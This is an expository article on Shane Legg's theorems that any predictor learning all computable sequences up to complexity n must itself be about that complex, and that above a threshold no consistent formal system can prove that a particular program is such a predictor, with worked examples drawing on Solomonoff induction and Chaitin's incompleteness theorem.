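# Unprovable predictive power and the claim that general intelligence must be found experimentally

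## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Sequence prediction is the task of guessing the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. Weather records, share prices and English text can all be written as sequences of 0s and 1s. In 2006 Shane Legg, then a doctoral student at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA) in Switzerland and later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved two limits on programs that predict. First, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Second, beyond a modest level of complexity, such programs still exist, but no fixed set of mathematical axioms is enough to prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg concluded that people could develop powerful artificial intelligence (AI) only by experiment.

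### How Legg worded it

The first version of the claim, in Legg's 2006 technical report IDSIA-12-06, was also the boldest. Legg wrote that very powerful prediction algorithms exist but that nobody can discover them mathematically, because of Gödel incompleteness. (Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to check, leaves some true statements without a proof.) Because prediction is fundamental to intelligence, Legg argued, beyond a moderate level of complexity the development of powerful AI algorithms "can only be an experimental science".

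Legg was more careful in the paper that grew out of the report, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He left that sentence out and wrote in the abstract that incompleteness "limits the power of mathematics to analyse and study prediction algorithms", and intelligent systems in general. He posted the paper online in June 2006 and presented it later that year at the International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory. The body of the paper still mentions experiment once, but for the more ordinary reason that highly complex theories are hard to work with. At some point, Legg argues, the development of very general predictors must therefore become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He then presents incompleteness as a stronger result, and there he is less cautious again, writing that past a certain complexity "it is impossible to find any of these algorithms using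 mathematics".

Two more versions followed in 2008. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) saw "no hope for a general learning algorithm" that a computer can run and that can learn any computable data. This claim is about which algorithms exist, and it needs no appeal to Gödel. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) repeated the passage from the first report almost word for word as far as the mention of Gödel, but now concluded that the result "significantly constrains our ability to design and analyse" powerful prediction algorithms and powerful AI algorithms. This is much weaker than the claim that experiment is the only method left.

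### Solomonoff induction and the question behind the paper

Legg's question starts from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It works on every pattern a computer could produce, but no computer can run it. The method starts with all the programs that write out 0s and 1s, and gives each a weight of 2^−k, where k is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. As the data come in, it removes each program whose output disagrees with them. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that continue with 0, does the same for those that continue with 1, and assigns each symbol a probability in proportion to its total.

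Suppose the data so far are 010101. A short program that alternates forever fits these data. So does a program that alternates three times and then writes only 1s, but it needs an extra instruction. If that instruction adds ten bits, the second program gets about a thousandth of the first one's weight, so the prediction strongly favors 0 as the next bit.

If some program of k bits writes the sequence, the method makes at most k wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs. That program starts with weight 2^−k and survives every test, so the total surviving weight never falls below 2^−k. Each time the heavier side of the bet turns out wrong, at least half of the total weight disappears. With a suitable encoding of programs, the total starts at no more than 1, so it can halve at most k times before it reaches 2^−k. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) proves a general form of this result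 in *Solomonoff Induction*, showing that a weighted mixture of predictors never loses more than a fixed amount against any predictor in the mixture, and that the amount depends only on that predictor's starting weight. Legg and colleagues express a closely related bound by saying that a learner who finds the truth alone makes an error no larger than the number of bits a teacher would need to state it.

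The method also works on random data, provided that a program can compute the probabilities. Marcus Hutter, Legg's supervisor, argued in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) that the method solves a range of philosophical problems in the older Bayesian approach to prediction. Citing him, Legg wrote that one could well consider the problem of sequence prediction solved if anyone could compute Solomonoff's predictions, but nobody can.

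The obstacle is that some programs stop producing output. Weighing the programs still under consideration requires knowing which of them will ever write another symbol, and no general procedure can tell a slow program from a stuck one. Running them all for longer and longer gives estimates that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how far off the current estimate is. According to Sterkenburg, a later estimate of a prediction may even be worse than an earlier one. A cleverer scheme would not solve the problem, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no method can be both computable and reliable on every computable pattern.

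Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that practical systems could treat his theory as a "gold standard" to approximate. Several existing methods do look like approximations. Under the principle of minimum description length, for instance, a learner looks for the shortest description of the data, and combining this principle with an ordinary data compressor gives a working predictor. But real compressors find some kinds of regularity and miss others. Legg found the same gap between theory and practice in attempts to scale down AIXI, Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. One working version could learn strategies for games with two moves per player, looking eight rounds ahead. Legg wanted to know whether people had just not yet seen how to turn the theory into practical algorithms, or whether something more fundamental prevented it. In particular, he asked whether a short,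 computable method could predict, if not every computable sequence, then at least all the simple ones.

Sterkenburg doubts that "approximating Solomonoff" means much, because for any predictor that a computer can run, one can choose the underlying definitions so that it counts as an approximation. Legg avoids this vagueness by specifying what the method has to achieve and then asking how long the program must be.

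### Sequences and predictors

A *string* is a finite row of 0s and 1s, and a *sequence* is an infinite one. A sequence is *computable* if some program writes it out symbol by symbol without end. The sequence 010101… is computable because a program can write 0, then 1, and repeat. The binary digits of π are also computable. Most sequences are not, because there are far more infinite sequences than programs. A standard example is the halting sequence, which has a 1 in position i exactly when the i-th program eventually stops. No program can write out this sequence. Legg leaves uncomputable sequences aside because no algorithm could predict them.

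A *total program* gives an answer on every input. A program that reads a string and returns its last symbol, or 0 if the string is empty, is total. A program that counts upwards in twos from the length of its input and answers only when the count is exactly 100 is not total, because it runs forever on inputs whose length is odd or greater than 100.

A *predictor* is a total program that reads the first symbols of a sequence and outputs a guess at the next one. For example, a simple predictor returns the second-to-last symbol, or 0 if the input has fewer than two symbols. On 010101…, its first guess (0) is right, its second (also 0) is wrong, and all later guesses are right.

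A predictor *learns to predict* a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses on it. In symbols, predictor p learns the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some t such that p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ t. The predictor that always guesses the last-but-one symbol learns 010101… after a single mistake. A predictor that always guesses 0 never learns this sequence, because it gets every 1 wrong. It does learn a sequence of a million 1s followed by only 0s, after a million mistakes. The definition doesn't require anyone to know when the last mistake will come, and nothing signals that it has passed. Legg took this notion from work by Janis Barzdin and E. Mark Gold on learning "in the limit".

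### Complexity and the sets C_n and P_n

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed *reference machine*, a universal computer U that everyone agrees to use. For a sequence ω,

K(ω) = min { |q| : U(q) = ω },

where q ranges over programs and |q| is the length of q. The complexity of 010101… is small. A sequence that opens with a million coin tosses and continues with 0s will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses. Predictors are programs and have a complexity as well, namely the length of the shortest program that computes the same guesses. So one can measure a predictor and the sequences it faces on the same scale.

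K depends on the reference machine. A machine with a built-in instruction for alternating symbols might need 3 bits for 010101…, while another needs 40. Any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine shifts all complexities by at most a constant. Legg's inequalities therefore hold "up to a constant". But that constant can be large. Sterkenburg stresses that, for any given sequence, one can choose two machines that make its complexity differ by any amount. A complexity of "1,000 bits" is therefore meaningful only for a specified machine.

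*C_n* is the set of computable sequences whose complexity is at most n bits. If the shortest program for 010101… on the reference machine is 20 bits long, then that sequence belongs to C_20 and every later set, but not to C_19. Each C_n is finite because there are only 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of n bits or fewer. C_10 therefore has at most 2,047 members, and C_20 has at most about two million.

*P_n* is the set of predictors that learn to predict every sequence in C_n. A predictor that learns two million of those sequences but fails on one is not in P_n. The last-but-one predictor learns 010101…, but it never stops making mistakes on 001001001…, so it is not in P_n once n is large enough for C_n to include that sequence. The larger n is, the more sequences a predictor in P_n must learn. In Legg's theorems, a "powerful" predictor is one that belongs to P_n for a large n.

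### Formal systems and proofs

A *formal system*, F, consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every step of a proof. Two examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), a short set of axioms about the whole numbers, and standard set theory (ZFC), in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of their ordinary work. A program can *list the proofs* of F by going through all finite texts in order of length and printing those that are valid proofs. The list for PA includes a proof that the last-but-one predictor learns 010101…. Searching the list for a proof of a given statement eventually succeeds if the statement has one, and otherwise goes on for ever.

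F is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger condition. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" produces a system that is consistent but not sound. The new axiom is false, but by another theorem of Gödel's the enlarged system still never proves a contradiction. Legg states his unprovability theorem for consistent systems.

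### What the setting leaves unlimited

Legg puts no limit on computing time, storage or the amount of data, and the data contain no noise. A predictor may spend a million years on each guess, run every program up to some length side by side, and be wrong a trillion times before it stops making mistakes.

Defining predictors this broadly makes negative results stronger. Every predictor that works within a real deadline on a real computer also belongs to Legg's larger class, so if nothing in the larger class is both short and powerful, nothing in the smaller one is. Legg notes that more realistic limits on the predictors would leave all the old problems in place and add new ones. He also considers making predictors more powerful by giving them an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, but rejects this because he wants a theory more realistic than Solomonoff's.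 For simplicity, he leaves out predictors that toss coins, which he argues would not escape the difficulty.

The positive result that some predictor with unlimited time learns all of C_n is no evidence that a usable predictor does. The reasoning about the smaller class of predictors also holds only if the sequences stay the same. Restricting the sequences along with the predictors creates a different problem, and Legg thought the way forward might lie there.

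### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the route from the mathematics to the first report's conclusion runs as follows.

1. For every n there is a predictor that learns to predict every sequence in C_n.
2. For every predictor there is also a computable sequence, at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor, on which all its guesses are wrong.
3. Every predictor in P_n therefore has a complexity of at least n bits, up to a constant.
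4. A short program can go through the proofs of a formal system F until it finds one of a statement "p is in P_n", and then print p.
5. If n is above some threshold m, that program is too short to print anything as complex as a member of P_n, so F contains no such proof.
6. For reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, m is in the order of 1,000, which is a moderate level of complexity.
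7. Mathematics therefore cannot discover the predictors in P_n for n above m, even though they exist.
8. Intelligent behaviour depends on prediction, so what holds for powerful predictors holds for powerful AI algorithms.
9. Beyond a moderate level of complexity, then, the development of powerful AI can only be an experimental science.

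## Why a predictor of all simple sequences must be long

The proof of the length bound uses a procedure that takes any predictor and builds a sequence on which the predictor's guesses are all wrong. The procedure is simple enough to carry out by hand.

### The diagonal sequence

Suppose a predictor repeats the last symbol it has read, and guesses 0 if it has read nothing. We can build a sequence by running it on the empty string and writing down the opposite of its guess, then running it on the resulting one-symbol string and adding the opposite of its new guess, and so on.

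| Symbols so far | Predictor's guess | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 101010…, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. This sequence is called the predictor's *diagonal sequence*. The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence, in which he changed the symbols along the diagonal of a table.

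The sequence 101010… is easy to predict, and the last-but-one predictor, which repeats the symbol two places back, learns it. But that predictor also has a diagonal sequence, on which it is always wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of the one two places back, which gives 110011001100…. A predictor that repeats the symbol four places back learns this sequence, but it too is always wrong on another one.

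Better predictors tend to have messier diagonal sequences. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1992), in *A Pseudorandom Sequence*, studied a method that finds the longest run of symbols at the end of the data that also occurs earlier. It then guesses the symbol that followed the most recent earlier occurrence. After 01001, for example, that run is 01, which was followed by 0 at the start, so the method guesses 0. On any sequence that ends up repeating itself, the method eventually stops making mistakes. If the first symbol is set to 0, its diagonal sequence begins 0100110101110001. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved that every finite string of 0s and 1s appears in it. In comments printed with their note, the statistician I. J. Good counted the 1s in the first 1,295 symbols, in rows of 35, and found them spread more evenly than coin tosses normally are. Yet a short program can generate the whole sequence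 by applying the method and flipping each guess.

Physicists have tried the same thing on a program that learns. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each of the last N symbols by a weight and guesses according to the sign of the total. After each symbol, a training rule adjusts the weights towards the symbol that came. In *Generation of unpredictable time series by a Neural Network*, Metzler, Kinzel and colleagues trained a perceptron on the opposite of its own output. Regular blocks such as 00000000 and 01010101 were rare in the resulting sequence. The weights can take only finitely many values in this set-up, so the sequence must eventually repeat, but the average cycle length grew roughly as 2.2^N in their simulations. *Predicting and generating time series by neural networks* reports that even a perceptron that starts from other weights, and so has a different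 diagonal sequence, guesses this one wrong about 78% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's method would learn the sequence, because the sequence eventually repeats.

### How complex the diagonal sequence is

Legg needed to know how long a program for the diagonal sequence has to be. Let p be any predictor, and take the shortest program that makes the same guesses, which is K(p) bits long. Put this program inside a loop that does the following:

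1. Start with an empty string.
2. Run the predictor on the string.
3. Write the opposite of its guess, and add that symbol to the end of the string.
4. Go back to step 2.

The loop never gets stuck, because a predictor is total. It therefore writes an infinite sequence, and the sequence is computable. The instructions for the loop take up some number of bits, c, which is the same for every predictor because the loop only uses the predictor's answers. If ω is the diagonal sequence of p, then

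K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

Suppose the loop takes 100 bits on the reference machine. A 5,000-bit predictor then has a diagonal sequence with a complexity of at most 5,100 bits.

The sequence can also be much simpler than the predictor. Suppose a predictor repeats the last symbol if the data begin with a 1, and otherwise uses a stored table of a million random bits. Its diagonal sequence is still 101010…, because the data begin with a 1 and so the predictor never uses the table.

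Putnam's 1963 argument already relied on flipping a predictor's guesses. The statistician A. P. Dawid used a similar construction in 1985 against statistical forecasting systems, though he did not measure the complexity of the sequences. *Antipredictable Sequences* (1998) came closer to Legg's lemma by observing that an algorithm "no more complicated" than the predictor can generate the sequence of flipped guesses. It adds that a predictor that beats chance on one sequence falls short of chance by the same margin on another that is no more complicated. For example, a predictor that always repeats the last symbol is right 90% of the time on a sequence in which 90% of the symbols repeat the one before, and 10% of the time on a sequence in which only 10% do. Legg's contribution in 2006 was to state the bound on the sequence's complexity in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so that it could be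 compared with the level n in C_n.

### The length bound

The proof now takes only a few lines. Let p be a member of P_n, and let ω be its diagonal sequence.

- All of p's guesses on ω are wrong, so p does not learn ω.
- But p learns everything in C_n. So ω is not in C_n, which means that K(ω) > n.
- The loop gives K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.
- Therefore K(p) + c > n, or K(p) > n − c.

With the illustrative loop of 100 bits, any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of more than n − 100 bits. This length bound is 900 bits for n = 1,000 and 999,900 bits for n = 1,000,000, so the constant hardly matters once n is large. For n below 100, the bound is negative and rules out no predictor.

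A predictor of 500 bits fails on some sequence of complexity 600 or less, even with unlimited time, memory and data. The person who wrote the predictor can also write out that sequence.

Guessing at random, with odds that depend on the data so far, doesn't help the predictor either. A slightly longer loop can simulate the predictor, estimate the probability of each guess accurately enough, and write the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess. For example, if a predictor repeats the last symbol 70% of the time and otherwise switches, the loop again writes an alternating sequence, and the predictor is right only 30% of the time after the first symbol. In general, as Legg points out, the chance of a correct guess is never significantly more than one half. Sterkenburg gives the corresponding argument for predictors that output probabilities instead of guesses, in which the next symbol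 is always one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The longer loop still has a fixed length, so the bound changes only by a constant.

### What short predictors can learn

The length bound still allows a predictor to be far simpler than a sequence it predicts. For example, the predictor that always guesses 0 is tiny, but it learns any sequence that consists of a string followed by 0s forever, however complex that string is.

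In his thesis, Legg gives a second example to address the possible objection that all the complexity in the first is at the beginning, and that the part the predictor gets right is trivial. The second example is a short predictor that learns every sequence consisting of some opening string followed by a block that repeats forever. For each pair (*a*, *b*) in the order (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and so on, it checks whether the data so far could be *a* opening symbols followed by repetitions of a block of *b* symbols. At the first pair that fits, it predicts that the block will keep repeating. If no pair fits before *a* + *b* exceeds the number of symbols read, it outputs a fixed symbol.

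On the data 110110, the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) all fail. The pair (1, 3) fits, with an opening of 1 and a repeating block of 101. The data end two symbols into the second copy of the block, so the predictor guesses the block's third symbol, 1, which is correct if the true sequence is 110 repeated forever. The method works because only finitely many pairs come before a correct one. Each of these either fits the whole sequence, in which case its guesses are right, or fails after finitely many symbols and is never used again.

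Now let the block be a million coin tosses. The complexity of the whole sequence is about a million bits, and cutting off the beginning does not reduce it by much, because any later stretch still contains the block. A program of perhaps a few hundred bits nevertheless learns the sequence. The program doesn't have to contain the block, because it can read the block from the data. Legg adds that more sophisticated predictors of this kind can learn every primitive recursive sequence. (Roughly, these are the sequences that a program can write using only loops with a known number of rounds.)

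This is consistent with the length bound, which applies to predictors that learn *all* of C_n. The repeating-block predictor learns some sequences of complexity a million, but it fails to learn its own diagonal sequence, whose complexity is at most a constant above the predictor's few hundred bits. So if the predictor and the loop that generates the diagonal sequence together take fewer than 1,000 bits, the predictor is not in P_n for any n ≥ 1,000.

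### A predictor that learns all of C_n

Legg proved that P_n is never empty, and that its shortest members are not much longer than the length bound requires. The bound would be of little interest if P_n were empty for large n.

A predictor for a single sequence can simply contain a program that writes the sequence and read off the next symbol, whatever the data are. To predict every sequence in C_n, a predictor could try running all programs of up to n bits and following those that agree with the data. It can generate these programs itself, so it does not need to store them. But some programs stall, and a predictor that waits for one will never output a prediction. Solomonoff's predictions are uncomputable for the same reason. Storing one bit per program to mark whether it stalls would solve the problem, but for n = 20 this would take about two million bits.

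Legg's predictor instead stores a single number h, the number of programs of at most n bits that write for ever. Given k symbols of data, the predictor proceeds as follows.

1. Run all programs of at most n bits side by side, a step of each in turn, until h of them have written at least k + 1 symbols.
2. Among these h programs, keep those whose first k symbols match the data.
3. Take the first remaining program in a fixed order, and output its symbol number k + 1. If no program remains, output 0.

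To see how the count does its work, suppose that there are only three programs, in this order:

- The *zeros program* writes 000…, one symbol per step.
- The *stalling program* writes a million 1s, one per step, and then runs on without ever writing again.
- The *slow program* writes 101010…, but takes a thousand steps over each symbol.

Two of the three programs write forever, so the right value of h is 2. Suppose the slow program generates the data. For each of the first million guesses, the zeros program and the stalling program are the first two to write enough symbols, so the predictor stops before it reaches the slow program's output. After the first two symbols, neither quick program matches the data, so the predictor falls back on 0, which is wrong every second time. It makes 500,001 mistakes in the first million symbols. For the next guess, it needs two programs that have written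 1,000,001 symbols. The stalling program never writes that many, so the predictor runs until the slow program does, and every guess from then on is right.

If the stored count is 1, the predictor stops as soon as the zeros program has written enough symbols. It never uses the slow program's output, so it keeps getting every second symbol of 101010… wrong forever.

If the stored count is 3, the predictor at first does better than with the right value, because it always runs until the slow program has caught up. On 101010… it makes only two mistakes in the first million guesses. It then looks for a third program with 1,000,001 symbols and hangs because there isn't one, so a program with a stored count of 3 doesn't qualify as a predictor.

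| Stored count | On 000… | On 101010… |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | no mistakes | 500,001 mistakes, then none |
| 1 (too low) | no mistakes | wrong every second time, for ever |
| 3 (too high) | a million correct guesses, then hangs | two mistakes in a million guesses, then hangs |

Someone who watched only the first million guesses would choose the version that hangs.

The same reasoning works for any n. With the right h, the predictor always answers, because h programs write for ever and each eventually produces k + 1 symbols. Each remaining program writes only a finite number of symbols, so once k is larger than the largest of these numbers, the h programs that the predictor finds are exactly those that write for ever. They write finitely many different sequences. Once the data are long enough to distinguish these sequences, only programs that write the true sequence still match, and the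 predictor makes no more mistakes. It therefore belongs to P_n. A count that is too high always makes the predictor hang eventually, but one that is slightly too low may still work if the programs it leaves out write sequences that quicker programs also write.

### What the extra length contains

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs to count, so h fits into n + 1 bits. The predictor also has to record the width of this field, from which it can compute n. Recording the width takes about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. The rest of the program is the same for every n. For n = 1,000, the count and its width take about 1,021 bits in total. Together with the length bound, this puts the complexity of the shortest member of P_n between n and n + 2 log₂ n, up to constants.

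A single count can replace the long list of marks because of a known trick with the halting problem, the problem of telling which programs eventually stop. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains that anyone who knows how many programs of up to j bits halt can run them all until that many have halted, and then knows that the others never will. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Chaitin (2003) says that settling N cases this way takes log₂ N bits. Legg's predictor gets something weaker from its count, because writing for ever, unlike halting, does not happen at a definite moment. The predictor's list of programs that write for ever is right from some point on, but there is no way to tell when that point has passed.

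h is also almost impossible to compress. If h for n = 1,000 had a description half as long, say 500 bits, then replacing h with that description in the predictor would give a member of P_1000 of little more than 500 bits. The length bound rules this out unless the constants are very large. For the same reason, no program can compute h from n for every n. Such a program would have a fixed length, so combining it with the predictor's other instructions and the few bits needed to write n would give members of P_n far shorter than n for large n.

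So nearly all of the length of Legg's predictor is information about which programs run forever, and no predictor in P_n can be much shorter. A predictor can't learn this information from the sequence. The repeating-block predictor can stay short because the sequence contains the million bits it needs, but in the example with three programs, no amount of 101010… would show whether the stalling program will ever write another symbol.

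## Why no proof can certify such a predictor

No finite test can confirm that the count h stored in Legg's predictor is right, so anyone relying on the predictor would want a proof. Legg's unprovability theorem rules out such a proof once n is large enough. Legg proves the theorem by adapting an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which grew out of a puzzle about naming numbers.

### From the Berry paradox to Chaitin's theorem

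The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" is paradoxical. English has 26 letters, so only finitely many phrases have under sixty letters, and they define only finitely many integers. Some positive integers therefore have no such phrase, and one of these must be the smallest. But the phrase above defines that integer in only 57 letters. Bertrand Russell, the first to discuss this paradox in print, credited it to G. G. Berry, a junior librarian at Oxford's Bodleian Library.

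The paradox arises because "definable" has no exact meaning in English. In Kolmogorov complexity, a program defines a string if it prints the string and stops. The phrase then becomes "the first string that no program of 10,000 bits or fewer prints". This string exists, and there is no paradox, because the new phrase isn't a program. Turning it into one would require a general method for telling which strings the short programs will eventually print, and no such method exists.

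A program cannot test whether a string is complex, but it can search for a *proof* that the string is complex. Chaitin used this in 1971 to show that for every suitable formal system F there is a constant c such that F proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than c", whatever the string x. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, describe the argument as a version of Berry's paradox. It uses a program with a number k built in, which does the following:

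1. List the proofs of F one after another.
2. Stop at the first proof of a statement "K(x) > k", for any string x.
3. Print x.

Suppose that a description of F and the instructions for searching through and checking its proofs take 5,000 bits. Writing down k takes about twice as many bits as k has binary digits, because the program also has to mark where the number ends. For k = 10,000, which has 14 binary digits, this comes to 28 bits, so the whole program has 5,028 bits. If the program ever stopped, it would print a string that F proves to have a complexity above 10,000. But the string's complexity would be at most 5,028, because a program of that length printed it. So if F proves only true statements, the program runs forever, and F contains no proof that any particular string has a complexity above 10,000.

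Such strings are nevertheless very common. There are fewer than 2^10,001 programs of at most 10,000 bits, and 2^10,100 strings of exactly 10,100 bits, so fewer than one in 2^99 of these strings can have a complexity of 10,000 or less. If x records the results of 10,100 coin tosses, "K(x) > 10,000" is almost certainly true, but F doesn't prove it. True upper bounds are easy to prove in F. To prove "K(x) ≤ 500", it is enough to give a program of at most 500 bits and check step by step that it prints x.

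A system can prove statements more complex than its own axioms, if complexity means program length. PA, for example, proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every n, including numbers with a million random digits. Calude and Jürgensen make this point in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* against Chaitin's "heuristic principle", which says that a system cannot prove anything more complex than its axioms. They repair the principle by subtracting a statement's length from its complexity. According to *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023), the claim that axioms of complexity N cannot prove a *specific object* to be much more complex than N only restates Chaitin's theorem.

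PA can prove many things about very long predictors. For example, it can easily prove that the earlier predictor with a stored table of a million random bits learns 111…, because the predictor never uses the table on that sequence. Chaitin's theorem is an obstacle only when the statement to be proved implies that the predictor itself is complex.

### The unprovability theorem

The statement "p is in P_n" is of that kind, because by the length bound every member of P_n has a complexity of more than n − c bits. Here c is the length of the loop that writes a diagonal sequence, again 100 bits in the examples.

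Legg fixes a number n and considers a program that does the following:

1. List the proofs of F one after another.
2. Stop at the first proof of a statement "p is in P_n", for any program p.
3. Print p.

The program can recognize a statement of this form just by comparing symbols, without interpreting or running p. If the search stops, a short program can make all of p's guesses by running the search to obtain p and then running p on the given data. The complexity of p is therefore at most the length of this short program, however long the text of p is.

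Suppose again that everything except n takes 5,000 bits, now including the instruction to run p. The numbers then compare as follows.

| n | If the search stops, K(p) is at most | By the length bound, K(p) is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,020 | 900 |
| 5,000 | 5,026 | 4,900 |
| 10,000 | 5,028 | 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,040 | 999,900 |

In the first two rows the limits are compatible, so the argument leaves open whether F has a proof of "p is in P_n" for some p. In the last two they contradict each other, so the search never stops and F has no such proof for any p. With these invented figures, the contradiction starts at n = 5,126 and remains for every larger n, because the middle column grows only with the number of digits in n. The threshold m would be at most 5,125.

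A proof about any member of P_10,000, however long that predictor is, would lead to the same contradiction. Suppose F could prove that a particular predictor of a billion bits is in P_10,000. That proof would appear somewhere on the list, so the search would stop there or earlier. The predictor it printed would have a complexity of at most 5,028 bits, because "the predictor in the first such proof on the list" describes it completely.

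The proof in Legg's 2006 paper has one inequality reversed. After describing the search program, the paper states that K(p) is *greater* than a term of order log n, up to a constant. K(p) could then also be greater than n, so there would be no contradiction. The contradiction requires K(p) to be *less* than that term, and Legg's 2008 thesis gives the correct inequality.

### Consistency or soundness

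Legg states the theorem for every consistent F. But his proof applies the length bound to the p that the search has found, and that bound holds only for programs that are actually in P_n. So the proof assumes that what F has proved about p is true.

A consistent system can prove false statements about learning. Let F be PA with the extra axiom "PA proves a contradiction". Consider a predictor that, given k symbols, checks the first k proofs on a fixed list of PA's proofs. If none of them proves a contradiction, it guesses 0. Otherwise it repeats the symbol two places back. F proves that the check eventually finds a contradiction, and therefore that the predictor learns 010101…. But if PA is consistent, the check never finds one, so the predictor always guesses 0 and gets every 1 wrong.

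If the search stopped at a false statement of this sort, the program it printed would not belong to P_n. The length bound would not apply to that program, so a short program could print it without contradiction.

Several accounts of Chaitin's theorem avoid the problem by assuming more than consistency. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) assumes that all theorems of the system are true, and *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) starts from a sound system. In *Re: Chaitin*, a 2001 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen wrote that the proof needs "some amount of soundness and not just consistency".

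Chaitin's theorem needs F to be sound only for statements of the form "K(x) > k", and a consistent F has this soundness if it contains a little arithmetic. Salehi and Seraji (2016) explain why in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property*. Suppose F proves "K(x) > k" and the statement is false. Then some program of at most k bits prints x and stops. Its run is finite, so even a weak system of arithmetic can check it and prove "K(x) ≤ k". F would then prove both a statement and its negation, which a consistent system cannot do.

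Legg's statements are harder to refute because if p fails to learn some sequence, it makes infinitely many mistakes, and no finite run can show that the mistakes will never stop. In the example above, F is consistent and still proves a false statement about learning. So one cannot simply reuse Salehi and Seraji's step to argue that F refutes every false statement of the form "p is in P_n".

But F only has to refute the statement for the one program that the search finds. Take n = 10,000 with the same figures, and suppose that F proves "p is in P_10,000" for some p. The search then stops at the first such p, and the following argument works within F.

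1. The search prints p. Its run is finite, so F can check it.
2. Put the search inside the loop that writes a diagonal sequence. The result is a definite program, q, of 5,028 + 100 = 5,128 bits. F can count these bits and prove that there are no more than 10,000.
3. Every member of P_10,000 is total, so F can prove from "p is in P_10,000" that p always answers. By induction, F then proves that q writes one symbol after another without end, and that each is the opposite of p's guess.
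4. So q writes a sequence in C_10,000 on which p is always wrong. This means that p is not in P_10,000.

F has now proved both that p is in P_10,000 and that it isn't. So if F is consistent, it can't prove "p is in P_10,000". This argument uses only what F proves and doesn't require its theorems to be true, so p need not actually belong to P_10,000 or even be total.

So Legg's theorem holds as he states it, provided that this reasoning can be carried out in F. Legg requires slightly less, only that F be rich enough to *express* the statements. The third step uses induction, which PA and ZFC both have. The same result also follows more directly, because a system of this strength can prove the length bound. If it could prove "p is in P_n", it could therefore also prove "K(p) > n − c", which Chaitin's theorem rules out for large n.

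The repaired argument also proves a little more than Legg claimed. Above the threshold, a consistent F proves no statement of the form "p is in P_n", whether true or false. Below the threshold, a consistent but unsound system may still certify a predictor that does not work.

### What F can still prove

Powerful predictors exist despite the unprovability theorem. Using Legg's construction, PA can prove, for every n, that P_n has a member. The stored count h is a whole number below 2^(n+1), so its possible values give a finite list of 2^(n+1) versions of Legg's predictor. PA proves that exactly one of these values is the number of programs of at most n bits that write forever, and that the version with this value is in P_n.

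For n = 10,000 the list has 2^10,001 entries. F proves that at least one of them is in P_10,000, but it does not prove this of any particular entry. Similarly, if F can neither prove nor disprove a sentence G, it still proves "G or not G".

In the earlier example with three programs, F could settle the count by examining them in turn. When n is larger, this method fails for some of the programs. One of them goes through PA's proofs, writing a 1 after each, and stops writing if it finds a proof of a contradiction. It writes forever if and only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

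F can rule out some values of h, but it cannot make the list short. Suppose that F proved of some list of 2^b programs that one of them is in P_10,000. A search program could find the first such list, and b more bits would be enough to pick the right entry. With the figures used so far, this would describe a member of P_10,000 in about 5,054 + b bits. By the length bound the description must have more than 9,900 bits, so b is greater than 4,800. Any list that F can prove to contain a member of P_10,000 therefore has more than 2^4,800 entries. (Consistency is enough for this result too, because on a shorter list F could refute each entry by the four steps above.)

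The unprovable truths are also hard to identify. Gödel's proof gives an algorithm that takes a formal system and produces a true sentence that the system does not prove. For Chaitin's theorem, Salehi and Seraji show that one can compute a constant c from a description of a formal system F, but that no algorithm can take every consistent F with enough arithmetic and produce a string x for which "K(x) > c" is true and unprovable in F.

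Suppose there were such an algorithm. Starting from a weak but sound system, we could use it to produce a string, add the new truth as an axiom, and repeat this with the enlarged system forever. Together, these axioms would form one consistent system whose proofs a program could list. That system would prove statements "K(x) > c" for larger and larger c, which would contradict Chaitin's theorem.

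For Chaitin's statements, a long series of coin tosses almost certainly gives a complex string, which the algorithm cannot produce. For Legg's list, one would have to pick a version of the predictor that works, and F cannot narrow the choice to fewer than 2^4,800 candidates.

### Faster and cleverer provers

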